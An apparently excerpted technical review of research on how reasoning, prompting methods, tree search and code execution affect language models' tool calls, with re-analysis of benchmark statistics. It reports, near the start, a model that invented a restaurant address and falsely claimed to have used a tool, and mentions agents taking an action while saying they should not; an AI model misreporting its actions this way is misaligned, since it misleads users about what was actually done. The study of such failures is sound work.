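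In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue that better reasoning makes this judgment worse in general. They study *tool hallucination*, which is calling a nonexistent or irrelevant tool when no suitable one is available. Their benchmark has two tests of 296 requests each. In the first, the user asks the model to use a specific tool, by name, but the model has no tools. Asked for a restaurant's address this way, Qwen2.5-7B made up an address and said it had used the tool. In the second, the model has one unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both tests is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

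The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason before calling tools. Its hallucination rates rose along with its reward. They then trained the same model only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. It got better at mathematics, and both hallucination rates rose again.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, they trained two copies of the model on the same tool tasks, with the same reward and settings. One had to reason before each call, and the other called tools directly.

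| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, unsuitable tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

A developer who ran only ordinary tests would have missed the problem and released the model. The reasoning copy's score on multi-turn BFCL tasks rose from 13.6 to 23.5, and its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points.

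This is the best evidence in the paper, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning. The reasoning copy gained far more reward, so it had also learned the tool tasks much more thoroughly. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of that copy, from when its reward was about 0.28. The training tasks also matter, because each one came with the tools needed to solve it, so neither copy ever earned a reward for declining to call a tool. Nacar and colleagues added requests that needed no tool to their Arabic training data to prevent unnecessary calls.

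Some of the rise in hallucinations after mathematics training may come from more direct answers rather than more invented tools. The grader, DeepSeek-R1, was instructed to count a reply as a hallucination if the model answered the question without a tool, and training on mathematics rewards a model for always producing an answer. Answering directly is still a fault when the model cannot know the answer.

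### Do the thinking-mode results support the general claim?

Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of models, and in every pair the reasoning version hallucinated more on both tests. In six pairs, the two versions are separate models with different training. For example, the hallucination rate with no tools was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and 1.0% for Kimi K2 and 4.4% for its thinking version. Only two pairs, both from the Qwen3 family, compare the same model with thinking on and off. The table converts their percentages into numbers of requests.

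| Model and test | Failures, thinking off | Failures, thinking on | Difference (of 296) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tool | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, unsuitable tool | 107 | 168 | 61 |
| Qwen3-32B, no tool | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B, unsuitable tool | 138 | 150 | 12 |

A difference of 4 requests is too small to show an effect. Even if thinking spoiled four requests and rescued none, McNemar's test would give p = 2 · (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Whether the differences of 11 and 12 are significant depends on how many requests changed in each direction, which the paper does not report. If thinking spoiled 12 requests and rescued none, p would be below 0.001. If it spoiled 42 and rescued 30, p would be about 0.2.

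The difference of 61 is far too large to be due to chance, but thinking may not be the only cause. In the test with an unsuitable tool, reasoning models received a different system prompt, which told them to think first and then make function calls. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* found that wording alone can change how often Qwen3-8B calls tools. In the test with no tools, all models received the same short prompt, and the two differences were only 4 and 11 requests.

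Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, found the opposite effect in the same family. Thinking reduced needless calls when no tool fitted, but made the model more likely to miss a call when it needed one. They interpret this as a shift in the model's overall tendency to call tools rather than better judgment of individual requests.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. When no tool fits, Ke and colleagues count only calls as errors, whereas the grader in *The Reasoning Trap* also penalises direct answers. A model that reasons, calls no tool and answers from memory would therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

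Which unsuitable tool the model is offered also matters. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built requests for which the only available tool seems suitable but can't fulfill them. For example, a user might ask whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, when the tool checks only Nintendo games. The tool seems suitable because the game's title and the region fit its parameters.

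When Liu and colleagues paired requests with random tools, each of their five models, with thinking off, called the tool at most 0.16% of the time. With tools that nearly fit the request, the rate was between 10% and 42%, and it reached 90% as they added parameters that the request could fill. A benchmark that uses random tools can therefore make a model look almost perfect at declining tools that don't fit.

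Results on newer models are also mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests models on robot instructions they should decline, for example because the object does not exist. It reports that GPT-5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning levels, and suggests that deliberation helps the model invent workarounds. Two studies of hallucination outside tool use found that the amount of reasoning had little effect. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8% both without reasoning and at the high setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at the maximum. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but no increase with a larger reasoning budget. If tool calls follow the pattern in these two studies, training matters more than reasoning length, and lowering the reasoning level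 will not remove the problem.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of *The Reasoning Trap* suggests. Training that rewards reasoning and tool calls, but never rewards declining to call a tool, can make a model much worse at recognising that no tool fits. Turning on thinking in a model that has already been trained can raise or lower the error rate.

### Reducing needless calls

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce hallucination in the model they had trained to reason and call tools. Instructing it to use only the tools provided hardly helped, lowering the hallucination rate when no tools were available from 90.2% to 87.5%. *Direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the better one, lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The preferred responses called the tool if it was available and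 otherwise admitted that it was missing. After this training, the model still used tools better than the original model but hallucinated more.

Two methods tested on one model can't establish their conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful, and Ke and colleagues have a counterexample. In their system, a simple classifier uses the activity of a small set of the model's internal units, at the end of either the prompt or the reasoning, to predict whether the model is about to make a needless call or miss a necessary one. The system adjusts the model's internal activity in the direction associated with correct behavior only if the classifier predicts an error.

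Across six small open models with thinking off, the average rate of needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and accuracy on requests that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Applying the adjustment to every request reduced calls to nonexistent tools but also hurt legitimate calls, so the gain depends on applying it selectively. The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers using a closed model through an interface don't have.

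### When a suitable tool exists

A model that rarely calls tools does well when no tool fits, so tests of whether a model declines to call a tool need to be paired with tests where tools are useful. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs. An agent could click and type, working from screenshots, or call a tool that did the same thing directly, such as setting the value of a spreadsheet cell. A tool could help with 230 of the 309 tasks. The researchers compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that reasons before acting and one that does not, and ran each five times with and without the tools.

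| | Thinking version | Non-thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Success with screenshots only | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Success with tools added | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks in which it called a tool | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Tasks it wrongly declared finished | 21.7% | 33.0% |
| Invented tool names | 0 | 97 |

Here only the model without reasoning invented tools, the opposite of what *The Reasoning Trap* would suggest. But all 97 invented names occurred in 2 tasks, so they are weak evidence of how common the error is. Fan and colleagues note that correcting them would barely change the total.

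The tools may not explain the whole change in success either. There were no tools for the image editor GIMP, but the non-thinking version's success rate on GIMP tasks fell from 57.7% to 34.6% in the runs with tools. On tasks with the media player VLC, the thinking version improved from 24.7% to 40.0% without calling any tools. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and random variation. They also note that the two versions differ in more than their reasoning, and claim only an association.

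When the researchers rewarded the thinking version for tool calls that ran, its use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve. Between 98% and 100% of its calls ran without an error, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls with complex search patterns had the intended effect. The tool reported success even when it had replaced nothing.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, give examples of thinking that led to a missed or badly formed call. In their system, a coordinating model delegates web searches, coding and file reading to helpers. With Qwen3-8B in every role, turning on thinking for the coordinator raised accuracy on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, from 12.7% to 23.0%. Across their five benchmarks, it also cut the average number of tool calls per question from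 2.7 to 1.1. Many of the dropped calls had been unnecessary. On competition mathematics, for example, the coordinator stopped using tools altogether, and its accuracy rose from 20% to 55%.

In other cases, the coordinator did worse because it had thought first:

- **It skipped a tool it needed.** The coordinator worked through a computation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. Without thinking, it had run code and got the right one.
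- **It distorted a query.** The coordinator already had a strong belief about part of the question, and searched for confirmation of that belief. Without thinking, it sent a neutral query and found the answer in one search.
- **It gave up early.** The coordinator reasoned that an online document would be inaccessible, and never searched for it.

Skipping the code and never searching are both missed calls. Ke and colleagues also found that thinking made missed calls more common in their tests. The distorted query is harder to detect because the call uses the right tool, fits the schema and runs.

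Żywot and colleagues also describe a case where thinking prevented an invented call. When asked about a line in an online video, the coordinator with thinking off called a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking on, it identified the tool as nonexistent and found the line with a web search. These are single examples from one small model, so they show which failures are possible but not how often they occur.

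Thinking can also make models worse at choosing among many tools. On StableToolBench, a benchmark with a large pool of tools, *ToolSearcher* scored the selected tools by F1, which falls when a model misses necessary tools or adds unnecessary ones. Turning thinking on lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. *ToolSearcher* suggests that the extra reasoning may have widened the search beyond what the request required.

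### Choosing a budget for a call

To choose a reasoning budget, a tester needs some requests with a suitable tool and some without. The second group should include near misses. For a flood application, the tester could remove the flood tool and leave a landslide tool that accepts the same district and rainfall file. The tester then counts the following errors at each budget.

| Error | Counted among | Flood example |
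|---|---|---|
| Missed call | Requests with a suitable tool | The model estimates the water depth itself |
| Wrong tool | Requests with a suitable tool | It calls the landslide tool |
| Wrong values | Calls to the right tool | It enters a neighbouring district |
| Invented tool | All requests | It calls a flood-report tool that is not on the list |
| Needless call | Requests without a suitable tool | It calls the landslide tool because nothing else is available |
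| Invented result | Requests without a suitable tool | It states a depth as if a tool had returned it |

For a model without a thinking mode, reasonable settings to compare are a direct call, free reasoning of about 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and a short template. The tester should check that the reasoning stops before it drifts to another subject. For a model trained to think, the tester can compare each available reasoning level, with enough tokens to finish, and thinking turned off if the model allows it. Constrained decoding can rule out invented tool names at any reasoning length, so reasoning isn't needed to prevent that error.

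The best setting depends on how often users ask for something that no tool can do. If q is the share of such requests, the overall error rate is

E = (1 − q) · (error rate with a suitable tool) + q · (error rate without one)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes errors on 15% of requests that have a suitable tool when thinking is off and on 17% when it is on. On requests with no suitable tool, the error rate is 30% with thinking off and 12% with it on. A benchmark in which every request has a suitable tool would favor turning thinking off. But if q is the share of real requests with no suitable tool, the two settings have the same overall error rate when 0.02 · (1 − q) = 0.18 · q, which gives q = 10%. Above that share, thinking is the better choice. If a needless call does five times as much damage as any other error, for example by issuing a refund, the threshold falls to about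 2%.

Models make needless calls often enough for this to matter. When *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) offered models only irrelevant tools, the leading models correctly refrained from calling any in 80.2% of cases on average, and open models did worse. A small test is not enough for a tool that can do serious harm. A model that makes a needless call 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 test requests without one.

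The model must also be able to decline to call a tool. If an application forces a call on every turn, each request without a suitable tool leads to an error, unless one of the options is a function that reports that no tool fits. A tester should check the log of calls as well as the reply, because an agent can issue a refund and then explain why it should not. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that pairs tasks an agent should carry out with similar ones it should not, distinguishes refusing in words from withholding the action.

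## How the prompting method and external search change the effect

A plan with several steps gives the model more places to reason than a single tool call does. The model can reason once at the start, before every step, or not in writing at all. In *external search*, a program outside the model generates candidate plans, scores them and selects among them. Chen and colleagues ran five prompting methods, two of them with external search, on all 233 DisasterBench tasks. They concluded that the prompting method determines whether reasoning training helps.

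### Five ways to elicit a plan

*Direct prompting* takes one call. The instructions tell the model to output only the plan, so for the flood request it has to choose the conversion tool without writing out its reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also takes one call, but the request ends with "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning before the plan.

In the usual form of *ReAct*, which the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the real result and then decides what to do next. A model that sent raw rainfall data to the flood tool would receive the error message and could add the conversion. DisasterBench runs no tools, so the model makes up the results. Its version of ReAct is therefore a chain of thought with a fixed layout, and the "observations" add no information from outside the model.

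*Tree of Thoughts* explores several lines of reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides it into a generator that proposes next steps, an evaluator that rates each partial solution (for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible"), and a search algorithm that decides which branches to extend. In DisasterBench, the model drafts seven candidates, then reads them all and votes five times for the best. The software keeps only the winner and runs a second round from it, which makes 2 · (7 + 5) = 24 calls. Models solved four-step tasks in these two rounds, so a candidate can evidently contain several steps.

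*Reasoning via Planning* (RAP) uses Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that builds a tree of partial solutions and spends more effort on the promising branches. The model proposes each next step and also predicts the situation that follows from it, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains. In DisasterBench, it splits the request into sub-questions, such as what data the flood tool needs, and answers each with a partial plan. One pass through the tree, called a rollout, works as follows:

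1. The software starts at the original request and moves down the tree, each time choosing the branch with the highest value of r̄ + √(ln Nₚ / N). Here r̄ is the branch's average reward so far, N is the number of visits to it, and Nₚ is the number of visits to its parent.
2. At the end of the branch, the model proposes up to 16 next sub-questions.
3. Each new branch gets the reward R = √(r₀ · r₁). The model supplies r₀ by judging whether the sub-question is useful, and r₁ measures how consistently it gives the same answer over repeated samples.
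4. The software passes the rewards back up the tree, which changes the choices in the next rollout.

The default is five rollouts, and the researchers estimate 50 to 200 calls per task.

| Method | Model calls per task | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 1 | 2 |
| ReAct | About 1 per step | 4 |
| Tree of Thoughts | About 24 | 2 |
| RAP | About 50 to 200 | 3 |

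The researchers estimated the figure for ReAct, but in their published prompt they ask for all the reasoning and the final plan in one response, which would take a single call.

### Results by method

The table gives exact match, the share of plans that equal the reference in every field, for six of the 14 models.

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | Tree of Thoughts | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
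| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.24% | 72.53% | 69.96% | 73.39% | 72.10% |
| Qwen3-Max | 55.79% | 62.66% | 62.23% | 63.95% | 63.09% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 57.51% | 66.52% | 61.37% | 62.23% | 61.37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.94% | 36.05% | 61.80% | 50.21% | 34.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.08% | 62.66% | 56.22% | 53.22% | 35.19% |
| Ministral-3B | 10.30% | 21.03% | 36.91% | 18.88% | 3.86% |

Chen and colleagues treat Qwen3-Max-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoning versions of Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. They conclude that the reasoning versions do better than their counterparts under chain-of-thought prompting, which matches how they were trained, and worse under direct prompting. They find little difference under RAP, and suggest that a model's reasoning style matters less when an outside program builds the plan. Converting the percentages into numbers of tasks makes these claims easier to test.

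| Reasoning version minus the other | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | Tree of Thoughts | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max pair | +4 | +9 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| DeepSeek pair | −9 | +62 | −13 | +7 | +2 |

The claim about direct prompting rests on the DeepSeek pair alone, and the Qwen pair shows the opposite. The nine-task gap is also weak evidence, because the published tables do not show how many tasks each model solved that the other failed. McNemar's test would give p = 0.004 if R1 failed nine tasks that V3.2 solved and solved none that V3.2 failed, but p = 0.14 if those counts were 19 and 10. The two DeepSeek models also differ in much more than reasoning training.

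Under chain of thought, both reasoning versions did better than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the DeepSeek gap is large because V3.2's score collapsed. R1 got 146 plans right, no more than Qwen3-Max did without reasoning training. When the researchers reran V3.2 with the same prompt in JSON mode, it got 145 right, which would reduce the gap from 62 tasks to one. The only other evidence of a reasoning advantage under chain of thought is the nine-task gap between the Qwen models.

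V3.2 and R1 solved almost the same number of tasks under RAP, but they failed in different ways. V3.2 stopped too early in 70 tasks after taking only steps that matched the reference, compared with 13 tasks for R1. R1's most common first failure was a parameter error, which occurred in 104 tasks, compared with 53 for V3.2.

Direct prompting was the only method without worked examples, which complicates any comparison with it. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers whatever the prompt, so its gain of 20 tasks from direct prompting to chain of thought may have come from the two examples. Llama-3.3-70B gained 47 tasks from the same change, but the number of its plans with all the right tools rose by only 14. Most of its gain therefore came from filling in the other fields correctly, which the examples show how to do.

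The ReAct prompt had the most examples, four, and one of them was the flood plan itself (rainfall prediction, data conversion, flood depth). The extra examples could explain part of ReAct's large advantage on small models, such as Ministral-14B's rise from 78 correct plans under chain of thought to 118 under ReAct. They cannot explain everything, because Llama-3.3-70B solved 90 tasks both under ReAct and under direct prompting, which had no examples.

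Chen and colleagues also conclude that the strongest models do best with search, but the margins over methods that use fewer calls are tiny. Gemini solved two more tasks with Tree of Thoughts than with chain of thought, using about 24 times as many calls. GPT-5.4 solved three more with RAP than with ReAct. RAP also varied between models, because the researchers cut the number of rollouts and samples for expensive models such as Gemini. A fairer test of search would give each method the same number of calls. For example, a tester could collect 24 chain-of-thought plans and take the most common one. If that did as well as Tree of Thoughts, the gain would come from having more attempts rather than from the search.

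### DeepSeek-V3.2's collapse under chain of thought

The main evidence for instruction clash is DeepSeek-V3.2's fall from 135 correct plans to 84, which is too large to blame on chance. Chen and colleagues argue that writing free-form reasoning and writing a strict plan are competing goals, and that the model pursued the first at the expense of the second. They note that the share of failures that began with a parameter error rose from 32.7% to 76.5%.

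The results for V3.2's other methods make the case look stranger. The last two columns count first failures.

| DeepSeek-V3.2, number of tasks | Exact match | All tools and step numbers right | First failure: parameters | First failure: wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 135 | 159 | 32 | 55 |
| Chain of thought | 84 | 96 | 114 | 30 |
| ReAct | 144 | 158 | 24 | 59 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 117 | 132 | 24 | 73 |

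ReAct also makes the model reason at length before the plan, yet V3.2 did better with it than with direct prompting, so written reasoning does not generally disrupt this model's plans. Of the 14 models, 12 did better with chain of thought than with direct prompting. Only V3.2 and Gemma-4-31B did worse, and Gemma-4-31B's drop was eight tasks.

The table also suggests that V3.2's errors went beyond wrong parameters for the right tools. Tool accuracy ignores parameters, so it would have stayed near 159 if only the parameters had been wrong, but it fell to 96. Of those 96 plans, 84 matched completely, which leaves 12 with the right tools, length and step numbers but an error elsewhere. At least 102 of the 114 plans labeled as parameter errors must therefore also have had a wrong step number, a wrong length or a wrong tool at a later step.

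Wrong step numbers could explain this. The required numbering starts at 0, but a model that has just reasoned through "step 1, step 2, step 3" could easily number its plan from 1. The scoring program checks step numbers before tools, so it would record a parameter error and score the plan 0 on tool accuracy, even if every tool and file were right.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose V3.2 would have done as well under chain of thought as it did in JSON mode, but misnumbered a share f of its plans, regardless of whether they were otherwise correct. Then 145 · (1 − f) = 84, so f is about 42%. In JSON mode, 48 plans failed first on a wrong tool. With 42% misnumbered, about 28 would still fail that way, close to the actual 30. The misnumbered plans would produce 98 parameter errors. If the correctly numbered plans had such errors as often as under direct prompting, they would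 add about 19, for a total of 117, compared with the actual 114.

This is an inference from the published tables, and other faults could produce the same pattern. For example, V3.2 might have written the step number as text instead of a number. Only the raw outputs can show the cause. A tester could check the step numbers in the 114 plans, renumber the steps from 0, update the references to match, and score the plans again. If most of the lost plans then match, the collapse was largely a numbering problem. If they still fail, the researchers' explanation becomes more plausible.

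Wrong numbering can still break a workflow. If the flood plan numbers its steps 1, 2 and 3, the flood tool in step 3 correctly refers to the conversion as step 2. A program that counts from 0 would read "step 2" as the third step, which is the flood tool itself. A few lines of code can correct a consistent numbering error, but not a plan that uses the wrong files. A developer who mistook the numbering error for a reasoning problem might switch off useful reasoning instead of renumbering the steps.

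The same pattern appears under RAP, where parameter errors of all kinds made up half of the first failures. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the search finds a plausible first tool but then fails to track parameters. Across the 14 models, RAP produced about 960 such failures, but only about 260 plans had the right tools, length and step numbers with an error elsewhere, so at least 700 of the 960 also had a wrong tool, length or step number. RAP assembles its final plan from partial plans, so the numbering could easily go wrong there too.

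### What the JSON-mode test changed

To check their explanation, Chen and colleagues ran V3.2 on the chain-of-thought prompt again with JSON mode on. Exact match recovered to 62.23%, above its 57.94% with direct prompting. They conclude that the model's reasoning had been sound and that enforcing the format from outside resolved the conflict.

However, JSON mode may have removed the reasoning as well. DeepSeek's guide to the setting, *JSON Output*, describes it as ensuring that the model outputs valid JSON, and the sample code parses the whole reply as JSON. Such a reply can't include prose before the plan, so V3.2 could have reasoned only in an extra JSON field, or in a separate thinking phase if one was active. If it did neither, the test compared a plan with reasoning to a plan without it, and the 62.23% is a score for direct prompting with two worked examples. The examples could then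 explain the gain of ten tasks over ordinary direct prompting.

JSON mode could have prevented the numbering error indirectly, because without a numbered list of reasoning steps before the plan, V3.2 had no other numbering to copy. It cannot have helped by correcting the syntax, since almost none of the chain-of-thought outputs had format errors. It also could not have forced the numbering to start at 0, because it doesn't enforce a schema.

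The setting's effect in this experiment is somewhat uncertain. The researchers reached the model through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, so JSON mode may have worked differently from DeepSeek's own version. They also ran the test once, on one model. Reading the replies would show whether V3.2 still reasoned in writing.

A cleaner test of instruction clash would use the same two examples in three conditions: the plan alone, reasoning and plan in one response, and reasoning in one call with the plan in the next. The tester would score the plans as written and again after renumbering their steps. If plans from the single response still scored lower than plans from the two calls after renumbering, the reasoning would be interfering with more than the step numbers.

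### Why search depends on self-evaluation

External search can help only if a reliable critic chooses among the candidate plans. Suppose a model writes a correct plan 40% of the time and drafts seven independent plans. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.6⁷, or 97%. But if the critic picks at random, the final plan is still correct only 40% of the time.

The arithmetic is simplest with two candidates. Let p be the chance that a plan is correct, and a the chance that the critic picks the correct plan when only one of them is. The final plan is correct with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)a, so the change compared with a single attempt is

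gain = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

Search raises the success rate if the critic's accuracy, a, is above one half and lowers it if a is below one half. If the success rate without search, p, is 40%, a critic that is right 90% of the time raises it to 59%, and one that is right 30% of the time lowers it to 30%.

Repeated voting magnifies both effects. If a critic's votes are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of five is right 68% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The votes in Tree of Thoughts are not really independent, because the same model casts all of them and may repeat the same mistake. For example, a model that wrongly treats raw rainfall data as valid input for the flood tool will include that error in its plans and then vote for the plans that contain it.

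RAP's consistency reward has the same weakness, because a model that repeats one wrong answer in all 32 samples gets the highest score. In DisasterBench, the software can make this worse because it sets the consistency reward to 1, the maximum, by default when sampling fails. If two branches both have a usefulness of 0.64, one with a measured consistency of 0.25 gets a reward of 0.4, while one whose sampling failed gets 0.8. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

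The results only partly support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that RAP did badly on small models because they are weak at self-evaluation. Ministral-8B solved 29 fewer tasks with RAP than with direct prompting, and Ministral-3B solved 15 fewer, but Llama-3.1-8B solved 29 more, and RAP was its best method. The largest drops, 55 and 44 tasks, were in the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 and R1. The researchers also attribute early stopping to weaker models, but it was concentrated in a few models, and V3.2 alone accounted for about a third of cases. Weak self-evaluation may still be the cause, since a model that plans well can judge partial plans badly, but the researchers never measured it separately.

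A tester can estimate *a*, the model's accuracy at choosing the better of two partial plans, without running a search. An expert prepares pairs of partial plans, one correct and one with a single error, such as a missing conversion. The tester asks the model which plan in each pair is better, showing the pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. The share of correct choices is the estimate of *a*. If it is close to 50%, paying for more candidates is a waste of money.

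Good scoring also matters outside disaster planning. Two surveys, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), report that the success of tree search often depends on how accurately the evaluator scores intermediate steps.

The amount of search also matters. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two search methods on small Llama models, with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per mathematics problem. With one of them, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, Llama-8B reached no complete answer on 74% of 500 test problems when given 3,000 tokens, because early ratings were noisy and the search spread its effort almost at random. With 10,000 tokens, the share fell to 31%.

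RAP is prone to the same problem at its default of five rollouts. After five visits to the parent, a branch with four visits and an average reward of 0.8 scores 0.8 + 0.63 = 1.43, where the second term is a bonus for rarely visited branches. A branch with one visit and a reward of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77, so the software tries the apparently worse branch next. The bonus is sensible in a long search, but in a very short one it outweighs most differences in quality.

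The second method that Mahila and colleagues tested merges lines of reasoning that look alike. It reached answers quickly but then ran out of branches because it had discarded some that were actually different. It used about 2,000 tokens on average, whether it had 3,000 or 10,000 available. With the smallest model, it reached an answer for about 42% of the easier school problems at every budget. A test at a single budget can therefore favor either method. These models had no special training in reasoning, so the exact budgets may not apply to current models.

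Larger searches become expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes running Monte Carlo tree search on one mathematics problem, estimating the value of each state by playing it through to the end. A single tree used up to 20 million tokens, which cost about $100 at the time, and could take half an hour. Even then, the search often abandoned steps it had given the highest possible rating.

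Search seems more useful when an outside check can replace the model's own judgment. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) notes that Monte Carlo tree search is particularly effective in domains with objective feedback. DisasterBench's 81 permitted links between tools and data could supply some of that feedback. A program with that list would reject any plan that feeds raw rainfall data to the flood tool, regardless of the model's confidence. DisasterBench's researchers withheld the links to test whether models could infer them, but a developer who has such a list has no reason to withhold it from the search.

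### Running code and revising without running it

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses code execution as the outside feedback. It measures how reliably a model takes the next step in a long exact computation, and separates the effect of running a program from the effect of having another chance to think.

The task is to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is either 0 or 1, and the formula's output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data with their outputs, and must find the next term. It first cancels out the known terms in each row. For example, if they add up to an odd number and the output is 0, the missing term must be 1. The model then works out which three of 12 variables make up that term, so a random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being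 right. At a *depth* of 255, meaning 255 known terms, canceling them out requires over 8,000 small checks, which a short program can do instantly.

The researchers tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without a tool for running code.

| Depth | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
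| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

At the greatest depth, Sol succeeded in 44 of 46 completed runs, and server errors stopped the other four. Without code at that depth, both models did about as badly as guessing, even though they could reason for as long as they needed and every request finished.

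Writing a program might help simply by making the model organise its thoughts or reconsider its answer. To test this, Koplow and colleagues had two small Qwen3 thinking models use code to solve a step at a depth of 31. They then kept the successful program and its output in the conversation, disabled execution, and gave the models the next step with new data. Each model could revise its initial prediction three times, but accuracy never rose above 0.4%, about chance level. Even with a working program to follow, the models could not carry out the method without execution.

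Revision did help when the model could run the revised program. At a depth of 127, one execution was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter model, but the 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running and repairing its code. At a depth of 31, total token use rose by at most about 35%, and the larger model often used fewer tokens with code than without, because the program replaced a long written calculation.

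The researchers designed this artificial task to require exact computation over a long sequence. A three-step flood plan does not require this, so the results do not predict how much code would help in DisasterBench. But they do give a reason to distrust methods that ask a model to inspect its own work without new information, as DisasterBench's versions of ReAct and Tree of Thoughts do. In a real flood application, testing the conversion tool on the planner's file would provide evidence that voting cannot.

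### Thinking between real tool calls

When tools return real results, a model can reason about each one before its next action. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the AI company MiniMax, calls this *interleaved thinking* and contrasts it with two alternatives. In one, the model does all its reasoning before the first action and cannot adapt to what the tools return. In the other, it reasons before every action, but the software deletes that reasoning from the conversation before the next turn, so the model must work out its plan again each turn.

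After its first call, the flood model might reason that the rainfall file is in the wrong format and must be converted. If the software deletes this reasoning, the next turn contains only the call and its result. MiniMax found that keeping earlier reasoning improved results across its agent benchmarks, especially in long web searches and software engineering, but published no figures for this comparison. Testers should therefore check whether the application keeps earlier reasoning, because if it doesn't, a test of thinking partly measures how well the model works without that reasoning.

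The benefit also depends on whether the model uses its thinking to interpret tool results or as a substitute for them. Żywot and colleagues, whose coordinating model skipped a calculation it should have run, attribute the failures in their case studies to internal reasoning replacing external checks. When thinking helped, the model often used it to break the task into steps or to include the user's conditions in its search queries.

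Li, Oh and colleagues (*Thinking Is Not Telling*, 2026) tested thinking in customer service, where the agent has to deal with a person as well as a database. They gave five models a "think" tool, which only lets an agent write a private note, and forced them to use it before every step. The tasks came from the shop and airline parts of τ-bench and from a set of phone tasks. The table shows the change in success rate compared with no think tool, averaged over three runs.

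| Model | Shop | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.3 points | −8.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −7.8 | +8.0 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5 | −5.2 | −8.7 | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −7.5 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.9 | −4.7 | −1.0 |

Ten of the 15 changes are losses. If thinking made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the table does not show that forced thinking is harmful in general. Still, thinking gave no dependable benefit, even when the models had real results to think about. The experiment is also weak evidence about built-in thinking, because the models had to write a note before every step, even when there was nothing to work out. GPT-5 and gpt-oss are already reasoning models, so they wrote the notes in addition to their usual reasoning.

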